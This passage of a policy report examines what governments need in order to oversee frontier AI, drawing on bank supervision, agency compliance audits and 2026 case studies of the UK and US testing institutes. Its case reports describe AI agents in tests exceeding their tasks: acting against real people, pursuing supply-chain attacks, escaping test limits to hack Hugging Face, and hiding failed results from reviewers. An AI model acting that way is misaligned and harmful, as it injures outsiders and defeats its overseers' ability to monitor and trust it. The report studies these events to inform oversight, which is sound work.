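Agarwal and colleagues also tested why some states were more lenient than others, and their results on resources are the most relevant to AI. Leniency had no systematic relation to the number of examiners per bank or to the supervisor's budget relative to the assets it oversaw. State supervisors that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, behaved more like the federal agencies. Counting only staff and money would have missed these differences. The local economy mattered more than any of these factors. When unemployment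 was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half, which suggests that state officials were reluctant to be hard on local banks in bad times. This is a problem of will rather than capacity, and it may also arise in a government that hosts a frontier developer and hopes for its investment. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter, perhaps because banks wanted to hire the best examiners.

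State supervisors objected strongly to an early version of the paper. Their association, CSBS (2012), wrote to the researchers that state and federal examiners share information and often work together, so no examination is truly independent. It also objected to the assumption that the harsher rating must be right. The first complaint does little to explain the results, because cooperation should bring ratings closer together. The second is fair, because a difference between two regulators shows that at least one of them is sometimes wrong, but not which one.

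Some evidence suggests that the stricter examiners' judgments were more accurate. Banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors, although other features of those states could explain this. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks happened to have a stricter supervisor early in the crisis, and their supervision tended to stay stricter because supervisors were too busy to give every bank the same attention. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, when the average chance was 3.4%. Supervisors also closed the failing banks about a year sooner, and the closures cost the deposit insurance fund less. But strictly supervised banks also lent less, in a recession when borrowers needed credit. Correia and colleagues therefore see stricter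 supervision as a trade-off.

Bank examiners disagree even within the same system. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Noise*, found that examiners gave different weights to the same problems even when they agreed on what the problems were. Management quality carried nearly half the total weight. The examiners' ratings still predicted trouble better than a simple model that used only financial data. Moderate limits on how much weight examiners could give to the more subjective parts improved the predictions further.

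The two sets of bank examiners had a common scale, written guidance, legal powers and generations of practice, and two of the federal agencies now employ more than 5,000 examiners between them. The two sets still reached systematically different results. AI evaluators have no common scale, and a difference in token budgets alone can change what they find. If several governments apply similar rules to the same model, their conclusions will probably differ by more than the bank examiners' did, and a developer could then quote whichever conclusion suited it.

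The number of companies also limits what anyone could learn from a rotation in AI. If AI ratings varied as much as bank ratings, researchers would need about 170 from each of two regulators to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.095 points. At 15 models a year, with both regulators rating every model, that would take 11 years. The economists had to rely on a rotation because banks change between examinations. But a stored AI model does not change, so two agencies with the same access could test the same version without seeing each other's results, then compare them. Joint tests like the one the British and American institutes ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet save effort, but they cannot show whether the two teams would have disagreed.

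## Surveys, interviews and checks of whether agencies did what they were told

Investigators could reconstruct how the FAA and the bank supervisors worked because those agencies had left decades of records. AI agencies have left far fewer, so researchers use quicker methods. Some researchers check whether officials carried out specific instructions about AI, and others ask officials what their agencies can do. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary ministries and regulators, not the few bodies that test frontier models.

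### Checking 45 legal instructions

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, asked whether the US government had obeyed three of its own AI laws: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. All three predate government testing of frontier models, and most of their instructions concern the government's own research, hiring and use of AI.

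The researchers listed each separate action the laws required of officials, 45 in all, and in October and November 2022 they searched for public proof that each had been done. Ongoing duties with no deadline were harder to check than tasks such as a report due within 90 days. When the wording of a requirement was ambiguous, the researchers gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

| Law | Implemented | Could not confirm | Not implemented |
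|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 leadership order | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020 trustworthy AI order | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These counts follow from the percentages that Lawrence and colleagues give for each law. (Their text puts the first total at 11, but the 27% they state fits 12, and two column headings in their table seem to be swapped.) Later writers usually repeat the paper's summary, that researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements. That summary is true but vague, because the government could have implemented anywhere from 27% of its instructions, if agencies did none of the 26 unconfirmed things, to 84%, if they did all of them.

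The seven clear failures are better evidence. They include all four of the AI in Government Act's requirements with deadlines. Under one, the government's personnel office had to estimate, by July 2022, how many AI staff each agency needed. Without that estimate, there was no official figure to compare with the counts of AI specialists in government.

Agencies with regulatory powers also had to publish a plan listing their legal authority over AI and the information they collected about it from companies. Only 5 of 41 did so. The five counted as having complied include the Department of Energy, which wrote "None" in every section, and the health department, which identified 11 statutes and more than 32 collections of information. The Department of Commerce, which now houses the American AI testing centre, did not publish a plan.

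An agency may have done the required work even if a document is missing. Agencies also had to publish inventories of the AI they used, and an agency without one might have had no AI to list. Lawrence and colleagues therefore looked at 49 agencies where an earlier study had found AI in use, and 23 of them had no inventory. The published inventories also had gaps. Customs and Border Protection's facial recognition system was not listed, although the agency had a public website about it.

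Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, made worse by orders that did not say which agencies they covered. They concede that agencies may also have expected the 2020 order not to last, because it was issued in the last weeks of a presidency. At least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the researchers released their findings in December 2022, so these agencies probably had enough staff to comply earlier but lacked a reason to hurry.

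### Better compliance and the missing audits

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, repeated the exercise for newer rules, using documents public by 20 October 2024. By then 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published a plan for complying or a statement that they used no AI. The earlier figure was 12%, but the two groups of agencies differ, and the new plans covered agencies' own use of AI rather than their powers over companies. Among all 86 agencies, with sub-agencies counted under their parents, the share was 64%, which is still a large improvement. The improvement came after the White House began giving much more attention to whether agencies complied.

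Capacity seems to have improved less than compliance. Agencies had to appoint a chief AI officer, but they could do so just by giving an existing manager a second title, and 71 of the 80 officers they named already had another senior job. Only the Department of Justice chose someone from outside government. One officer told Wang and colleagues that the council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI.

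Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 28 named obstacles, most often money, expertise and technical infrastructure. Officials do not seem to have reported these shortages to get more money, although they have a motive to exaggerate them. About two-thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for any specific AI funding for 2025. Those that did, apart from the Department of Defense, requested an average of $270,000 for their AI officers' work, less than IFP's estimate of the yearly cost of one CAISI employee. Uncertainty about the budget may have discouraged requests.

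Auditors with access to internal records can get different results from outsiders. Wang and colleagues note that Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the AI management and hiring requirements it checked, which were due in March 2024, while outside researchers had more trouble verifying compliance. Those 13 were a selection from a newer order, so access does not fully explain the contrast with the 2022 results. The rules have also kept changing. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements, and the Atlantic Council describes further White House memos on buying and using AI, including new requirements for generative AI.

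Compliance at one stage is also weak evidence of compliance at the next. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that only nine of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities contained explicit AI safeguards. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of those grants, points out that officials cannot attach conditions to AI spending until they know what counts as AI. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Crisis* (2026) cites a European Parliament research report as finding that, by March, only 8 of 27 EU member states had named a contact point for enforcing the Act. If that second-hand figure is right, most member states had missed a step that required very little technical skill.

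No official auditor seems to have published an audit of UK AISI or its American counterpart. GAO has examined how agencies buy AI, which is different from overseeing the companies that make it. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) shows that UK AISI's parent department postponed five of the committee's recommendations, including a framework for buying AI, partly because it lacked resources. The department may therefore struggle with routine AI work even if its testing institute is excellent.

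Without audits, outsiders depend heavily on what the institutes choose to report. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), for example, lists CAISI's tests of general abilities, national security risks, Chinese models and the security of AI agents. An auditor could measure the output of such activities by finding out when each result reached a decision-maker and whether the developer then fixed anything.

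### What data protection authorities leave undone

Data protection authorities are a useful comparison for the EU AI Office because since 2018 they have enforced a demanding digital law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also requires governments to give them enough staff and money. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 officials from these authorities across all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023. At most authorities, FRA separately interviewed the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and one who handled complaints or investigations.

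A large majority of respondents said shortages of money and staff were a major obstacle. Governments had raised budgets when the law took effect, but the work had grown too, because the authorities must deal with every complaint, even petty ones. Many authorities put complaints first and neglected other duties, and some could not open investigations on their own initiative.

Staff counts don't show how many people an authority has left after handling complaints. Suppose one authority has 100 staff and needs 90 of them for complaints, while another has 40 and needs 15. The smaller one has 25 people free to look for unreported problems, and the larger one has 10. Legislators who give the public a right to complain about AI models would need to allow for this workload, or an AI regulator's best engineers could spend their time on correspondence.

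The interviews match the evidence from AI institutes on hiring. Officials told FRA that they struggled to compete with private employers for technical and legal experts. Some added that their countries recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists who then have to learn the subject on the job. Officials also had trouble assessing electronic evidence, which extra staff would help with. In many countries, the organisations they investigated had no duty to cooperate, and only legislators can create one.

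FRA did not fact-check what the officials said. It promised them confidentiality, which may have made them more candid but prevents anyone else from checking their claims. The officials also stood to gain if governments believed them. FRA had found similar shortages in 2010 and 2014, which could mean that the shortages are chronic or that regulators report shortages regardless of how well resourced they are.

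An authority's general complaint that it is short of staff is weak evidence of a real shortage if well-staffed authorities tend to complain too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all authorities are short of staff, and that 95% of those complain, as do 80% of the others. A complaint then raises the chance of a real shortage only from 50% to 54%. An admission that the authority has stopped doing part of its legal job is stronger evidence, because it is embarrassing. If 60% of understaffed authorities would admit this, but only 10% of the others, an admission raises the chance from 50% to 86%. Officials' accounts of investigations they never opened therefore deserve more weight than their complaints about money.

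### British regulators before ChatGPT

The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 study for the British government, drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. Many of the regulators were at an early stage with AI. Interviewees reported gaps in knowledge and skills, poor coordination between regulators, weak leadership on organisational change, and too little money. They also said it was hard to attract and keep specialists. UK AISI and the EU AI Office later had the same difficulty.

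The study shows how much the regulators duplicate one another's efforts, which a count of each agency's staff cannot. It recommended a shared hub to train staff, build common tools and pool expertise. The host was to be an independent, respected centre of excellence in AI, a description that fits the Alan Turing Institute itself. Pooling scarce experts makes sense whoever proposes it, but the institute had an interest in the recommendation.

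The government later offered a £10 million package to build regulators' expertise. The AI Standards Hub, which the institute helps to run, judged this insufficient. UK AISI alone receives more than six times as much every year. techUK, which represents technology companies, also argued for more funding for regulators. This is useful evidence because its members do not receive the money, although companies that want quick decisions and clear guidance would benefit from better-staffed regulators.

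More recent evidence is mostly about regulators' ability to use AI, which the Turing study treated as related to, but separate from, their ability to regulate it. Lagonsin (2026), *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight*, describes four regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, that now use generative AI in their regular work. A regulator that summarises documents with a chatbot may still not know how to test one. Narayan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*, is a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question about how adequate British AI regulation is. In it, the minister repeats a commitment to boost regulators' capabilities.

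Interviews also depend on officials knowing what they lack. The Turing study came out before ChatGPT, so its interviewees could hardly have asked for people who knew how to elicit a frontier model's full abilities. Even a specialist evaluator may use too small a token budget, underestimate every new model as a result, and honestly report that its tests are adequate. Such unnoticed gaps make capacity look better than it is. The desire for more funding biases answers the other way, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

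### How officials rate one another's agencies

To avoid self-reports, *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (Richardson, Clinton and Lewis, 2018) used a 2014 survey that asked senior US officials to rate the workforces of several other agencies from 1 (not at all skilled) to 5 (very skilled). Officials may be unwilling to call their own colleagues unskilled, but they work closely enough with other agencies to form a view.

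Some people rate more harshly than others, so the researchers used a model much like Hanson and Sigman's, but with a constant and slope for each rater instead of each indicator. Suppose one official gives an average agency a 3 and adds half a point for each standard deviation of skill, while another starts at 4 and adds a full point. A rating of 4 from the first official means the agency is two standard deviations above average, but the same rating from the second means it is average. The model also gave extra weight to officials who worked with the agency often.

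Richardson and colleagues scored 159 agencies in this way, with zero as the average and one as the standard deviation.

| Agency | Skill score | 95% range | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 1.80 | 1.38 to 2.21 | 56 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1.23 | 0.67 to 1.79 | 25 |
| FDA | 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.66 | 84 |
| NIST | 0.34 | –0.51 to 1.18 | 31 |
| FAA | –0.04 | –0.58 to 0.52 | 43 |
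| Department of Commerce | –0.57 | –0.85 to –0.29 | 93 |

NIST, which houses the American testing centre, CAISI, scores slightly above average, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it could rank above as few as about 30% of agencies or as many as about 88%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, there is about a 98% chance that NIST has a better reputation than its parent department, Commerce. This is further evidence for Fukuyama's point that an average can hide a good agency. The survey did not cover the testing centre itself, which was set up nine years later. Transformer judged in 2026 that CAISI had the right expertise but lacked money, authority and influence, none of which the survey's question on skill would have captured.

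The FAA's score shows the risk of relying on reputation. In late 2014, halfway through the certification of the 737 MAX, officials rated the agency's staff as about average. They were judging the whole agency, where most employees have no part in approving aircraft designs, and they could not have known that 24 engineers were struggling to supervise Boeing. Only 24% of the officials contacted answered any of the survey. Richardson and colleagues recommend the scores mainly as a measure of what senior officials believe.

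Later surveys returned to asking people about their own workplaces. The 2020 round of the Partnership for Public Service's *Survey on the Future of Government Service* had 992 responses when early results came out. Government Executive's *Nearly half of federal execs with workforce issues point to political pressure* reports that 60% of senior officials said workforce weaknesses were a significant obstacle. More than four in ten of those with an inadequate workforce named political pressure as a cause, one that neither a larger budget nor faster hiring would fix.

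*Bureaucratic Autonomy and the Policymaking Capacity of United States Agencies, 1998–2021* criticises researchers for relying on either workforce size or employees' opinions of their own skills, when theories of delegation are about expertise and experience. Personnel records, which researchers used for Brazil's agencies, would be a better source for AI institutes too, especially if they show what staff did before joining. Opinion data are also becoming scarcer in the United States. According to the Partnership for Public Service, the government's personnel office cancelled its annual survey of federal employees in August 2025.

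## Case reports: government testing in the UK and the US

Surveys and personnel records describe agencies in ordinary times, so they are a poor guide to how a testing body copes with an accident or with a developer that stops cooperating. UK AISI faced both in 2026, while CAISI in the US lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its findings. Two governments in one year are too small a sample to show how often such problems occur. The American evidence is also weaker than the British because much of it comes from anonymous officials, whereas UK AISI published many of the facts about its own troubles.

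| 2026 | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April | UK AISI tests Claude Mythos Preview | CAISSI's new director is out within days |
| 2 June | | White House publishes Executive Order 14409 |
| 10 June | | Press reports that CAISSI must stop publishing on model capabilities |
| 12 June | | Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models |
| 28 July | UK AISI finds that agents in a test have acted against real people | |
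| August | UK AISI pauses its riskiest tests | White House completes a testing framework but does not publish it |
| 24 September | | Press reports that the White House wants to test models before UK AISI |
| 1 October | UK AISI announces that most testing can resume | |
| 11 October | | Press reports that the White House has dropped its request |
| 8 November | | Press reports that CAISSI staff answer informally to the White House |
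| 29 November | UK AISI writes to the prime minister | |

### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos

In April, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model searches a deliberately vulnerable system for a hidden string of text. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued the steady progress of earlier models on these challenges and was much better than those models at simulated attacks with many steps. A few weeks later, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and described it as the second model to complete one of the simulations, presumably after Mythos Preview.

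Few outsiders could check Anthropic's account of the model, because the company had restricted it to selected users. Some of these users used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that some people regarded the restricted release as a publicity stunt. UK AISI's results made that harder to believe, because the institute had built the simulations itself and had no commercial interest in the outcome.

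The test shows what skilled staff can do with voluntary access. UK AISI could not have delayed the release or ordered Anthropic to strengthen the model's safeguards, but it did not need to, because Anthropic had already chosen to be cautious. A developer more eager to release its model could have ignored the same findings.

### Executive Order 14409

Two months later, the US government began to change the terms on which anyone could see such models. Executive Order 14409, which the White House published on 2 June, creates a classified process for deciding which models the government should examine first. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

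1. A small group of national security officials builds classified tests of hacking ability and sets a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer can then release it to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

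Participation under the order is voluntary. When a developer does take part, 30 days is generous, more than four times what UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the most important decision, how the NSA classifies the model, comes before the 30 days begin. The NSA must therefore either see the model even earlier or rely on the developer's own test results.

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, objects mainly to the NSA's double role. The NSA's director helps set the standard and also makes the final decision about whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, such as a kind of attack that the tests overlook.

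There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because developers could train a model on published questions and hostile governments could learn which attacks the NSA worries about most. But the order also leaves unpublished how many models the government has examined, how long each examination took and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The government could disclose all of this without revealing any test questions. It could also publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order does not define. Those criteria matter because a company that sells security to power stations, for example, has a lot to gain from seeing a new model before its competitors.

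The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the tests, while government officials with security clearances keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. The proposal would deal well with the shortage of skilled staff and the risk of capture by industry, but it would do less for independence from the government. The centres would work under the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a laboratory that told the NSA its threshold was wrong would be criticising part of its own customer.

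### The June directive

Ten days after the order, the administration used a much stronger power. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulty of blocking only foreign nationals.

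RUSI reports that the directive cited technologies essential to national security. It also reports that officials and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak (a way to bypass the models' safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. After a G7 summit in France later that month, the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for judging how serious such flaws are.

CAISI has no power to stop a release, but the department that houses it evidently does. Export controls gave Lutnick something close to a licensing authority without the usual parts of a licensing system. There was no published standard for Anthropic to meet, and the attempt to write one came only after the order. The power was also poorly targeted, because an export directive distinguishes people by nationality, which has little to do with whether a jailbreak is dangerous. A licensing regulator could have demanded a repair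 or restricted the model to customers who had passed checks.

Officials may have been right about the flaw, but outsiders can't check, because the government published no technical assessment of it and CAISI had apparently just been barred from publishing one. Two days before the directive, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a justified emergency measure from an attempt to punish a company that had already fought the Pentagon in court. RUSI leans towards punishment as the explanation, at least in part, and regards Anthropic as the public example of what Washington can do to a developer. The evidence fits that reading, but it would also fit an honest technical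 disagreement in which officials acted too quickly.

Publication did not stop completely. In late July a joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared on UK AISI's website, and in October the company Scale published the chemistry benchmark it had built with CAISSI. Neither contained a verdict on a new American model. If the restriction applies mainly to American models, CAISSI will tell the public when a Chinese model trails its American rivals but not when an American model is dangerous. The overall picture would then be misleading even if every published finding were accurate.

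### When a test harmed outsiders

UK AISI regained access to Mythos 5 within weeks and was testing the model by 28 July. That day, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the institute had given AI agents access to the open internet in a routine hacking test and switched off some of their safety filters, to see what a real attacker could do with them. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond its task and took action against real people and organisations.

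Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were involved in the incident. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) quotes UK AISI describing some of the behaviour as "novel and potentially deceptive". Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack through software or services that the target relies on. On 23 October, UK AISI published a study of why it did so.

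The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and told the public a week later. That hour does not include the time before anyone noticed. The agents' activity was sustained, and the institute introduced real-time monitoring of tests only later. Staff had presumably planned to read the transcripts afterwards, which is far too late if an agent can reach the internet, though adequate if it is confined to a simulation.

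A smaller test could easily have missed the problem, which appeared in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If every run carried that risk independently, an evaluator who made ten attempts, the institute's usual number for a narrow task, would have a 43% chance of never seeing it. The risk probably varied between models, so that chance would be higher for some of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs tests and the environments they run in. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), posted on 1 October, the institute announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing that week. Several of its teams had worked on the changes, with help from the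 National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency.

The pause therefore lasted about two months. By February, UK AISI had found that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling in under five months. At that rate, it grows by about a third in two months, so the institute's job was noticeably harder when the pause ended. The delay would not have shown up in budget or headcount figures, because the staff were still employed and the computers were still running.

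The incident also means that any measure of access as an input should take the evaluator's own security into account. The more evaluators work with models without safeguards, the closer their security has to be to a developer's. Companies have good reason to refuse access to an institute that cannot contain what it tests. The repairs may also make tests underestimate the danger, because they restrict the open internet, which an attacker can use freely. UK AISI will need to build convincing imitations of the internet or accept slightly less realistic results.

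Developers had similar accidents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also questioned why Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, could continue to chair ARIA, a public research funder, after taking a lobbying role at Anthropic.

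### Seventeen days in the autumn

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. In its announcement, the company limited access to a set of American organisations and promised to work with the US government on extending access to partners abroad. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) called this the second blow to the institute in a month.

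Politico reported the reason two days later. The White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because the companies were American. A British official confirmed the report. Donald Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met in New York on the day the new models came out.

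On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) adds that neither the White House nor the companies had replied to requests for comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the loss of access and its return, but they are measuring the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The actual gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report, and the institute may not have received the model on the day sharing was permitted. UK AISI had certainly tested another new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November.

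Seventeen days is longer than evaluators often have before a release. When the reversal became public, Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had been out for 19 days, so UK AISI could no longer test them before launch. It could still pay to use them, as any customer can, but it had lost the chance to find flaws before other people did. Mythos 5.1 had no public version, so UK AISI could not use it as a customer either.

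The practical harm was probably smaller than it could have been, because UK AISI's riskiest tests were still on hold for the first week and it had older models to study. On 28 September, during the dispute, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

On 25 September the institute still had as many engineers as in the spring, the same budget and the same claim on national supercomputers, so measures of staff, money and computing power would have shown no change. These resources didn't help, because the companies held the models and a foreign government had more influence over the companies. The institute could only wait, because it had never had the fourth input, legal authority.

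A British law requiring developers to hand over their models would have helped against this request, because the White House was asking informally and a legal duty in Britain would have given the company a respectable reason to refuse. Under a formal order like the June directive, the same law would have left the company with conflicting commands from two governments. It would probably have obeyed the government of the country where it has its offices and data centres, and stopped selling the model in Britain. A statute therefore gives a government less power over a foreign developer than its text suggests, particularly if the developer could do without that country's market.

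A rule that US agencies test first would weaken foreign evaluators even if everyone followed it in good faith. If US agencies took their full 30 days, and UK AISI then took the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, the developer would wait about 58 days, compared with 30 if both tested at once. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizons grow by more than 40% in 58 days. Few companies would delay a release that long, so the second tester would usually get only the days left before release.

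Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help certify private British evaluators, set requirements for testing the models used in critical infrastructure, and lead research on verification, where a body from outside the two AI superpowers might be more widely trusted. This is a sensible precaution, and it would keep good engineers productive during another dispute. But ministers would not learn from this work whether next month's model is dangerous, which is what most of the institute's staff are there to determine.

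### Who directs CAISSI

The United States had the opposite problem. Its government had plenty of influence over developers, but its testing centre was small and lacked stable leadership. The administration fired one director in April, within days of hiring him, and his successor resigned after a few months. Turnover alone does not prove decline. UK AISI also changed directors, with Adam Beaumont in the post last December and Henry de Zoete by September, but it kept publishing throughout.

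White House officials were meanwhile gaining control of the American centre. In about April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage CAISSI jointly, according to an October Reuters report citing The Information. The Information also reported that the three CAISSI officials due to move to the White House would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

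Critics told the Associated Press that they feared politicians might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Several facts support this fear. The administration had already stopped most publication. Hostility to Anthropic had apparently contributed to the firing of the director who held the post in April. And the national cyber director, who helps manage the centre, heads the office that asked companies to withhold their models from British testers.

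The same office has also resisted disclosure. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued several agencies for information about the framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the national cyber director's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

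Other people see the link to the White House as an opportunity, because it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is also plausible. Nobody in government or industry has to listen to CAISI, whereas Anthropic suspended two models when the commerce secretary told it to and seems to have kept a third from the British when the White House asked. A finding sent straight to such officials could change a developer's behaviour faster than a report on NIST's website. The centre also had little independence before, since it belonged to a department run by Lutnick, a political appointee.

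So far there is more evidence of lost independence than of added influence. The administration has halted most publication but had provided no extra money by November. Influence also depends on whether the president wants test results. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He asked companies that month for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. However, on 9 October a new presidential task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Trump has asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

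The two readings are compatible, since CAISI could gain influence over decisions while losing the ability to contradict the people making them. Fukuyama's argument about autonomy suggests that this would be a poor exchange, because an agency with expert staff should have more freedom than a weak one. It will be hard to tell whether this has happened while the centre stays silent. If CAISI publishes nothing about a new model, it may have found no danger, found one that the developer quietly fixed, given a serious warning that officials ignored, or never tested the model. Milgrom's theory implies that outsiders should treat silence as bad news, but national security is always a possible innocent explanation.

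Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Congress could narrow the possibilities without making secrets public by requiring CAISI to give a committee with security clearance every finding it sends to the White House, with the date and the developer's response. A larger budget and a return to publishing would support the hopeful reading, as would one documented case in which the centre's results went against the wishes of a company the White House favoured.

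### The letter to the prime minister

UK AISI's relations with its own government were much more open. On 29 November its directors wrote a four-page letter to Burnham, which the government published the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. The directors stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their view that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

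Some of the support came from the institute's own tests, which measured how long a hacking task models can complete. That length had once doubled every eight months, but by February it was doubling in under five. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the institute's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When reviewing transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the reasoning traces. This is surprising, because the reasoning should make violations easier to spot. It is also worrying for developers and governments that hope to use one AI model to supervise another. The model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs,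 so these figures mostly describe its behavior when it suspects a test.

The directors of UK AISI, the best-staffed testing body in the world, were most concerned about how fast companies are automating their own research, but the letter had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. It cited Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It also cited OpenAI, which valued its use of research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. No independent party has audited either figure. UK AISI can test a model that a company gives it, but it has no right to inspect the records that would show how the company builds the next one.

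An institute that warns of growing danger may also expect more funding, so its warnings need some scrutiny. In this case, the Budget had already put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils before the institute gave its warning. The directors also admitted their uncertainty in the sentence most likely to make headlines, which is unusual for people trying to frighten a minister into spending more.

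Unlike most evaluations, the letter quickly reached the prime minister, and he acted on it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what Burnham announced on 30 November. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its principles include that developers should be open about risks and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage them. UK AISI will propose standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December and will offer its expertise to other governments.

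Burnham had an unusually good opportunity to ask for legal powers. The Department for Work and Pensions had just had to take services offline because of an attack that the government believed AI had enabled, and the access dispute had ended barely seven weeks earlier. He asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but he did not announce a law requiring either. The cybersecurity bill he promised to pass will require hospitals, energy suppliers and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. His announcement included no similar duty for the developers of the models that attackers may be using.

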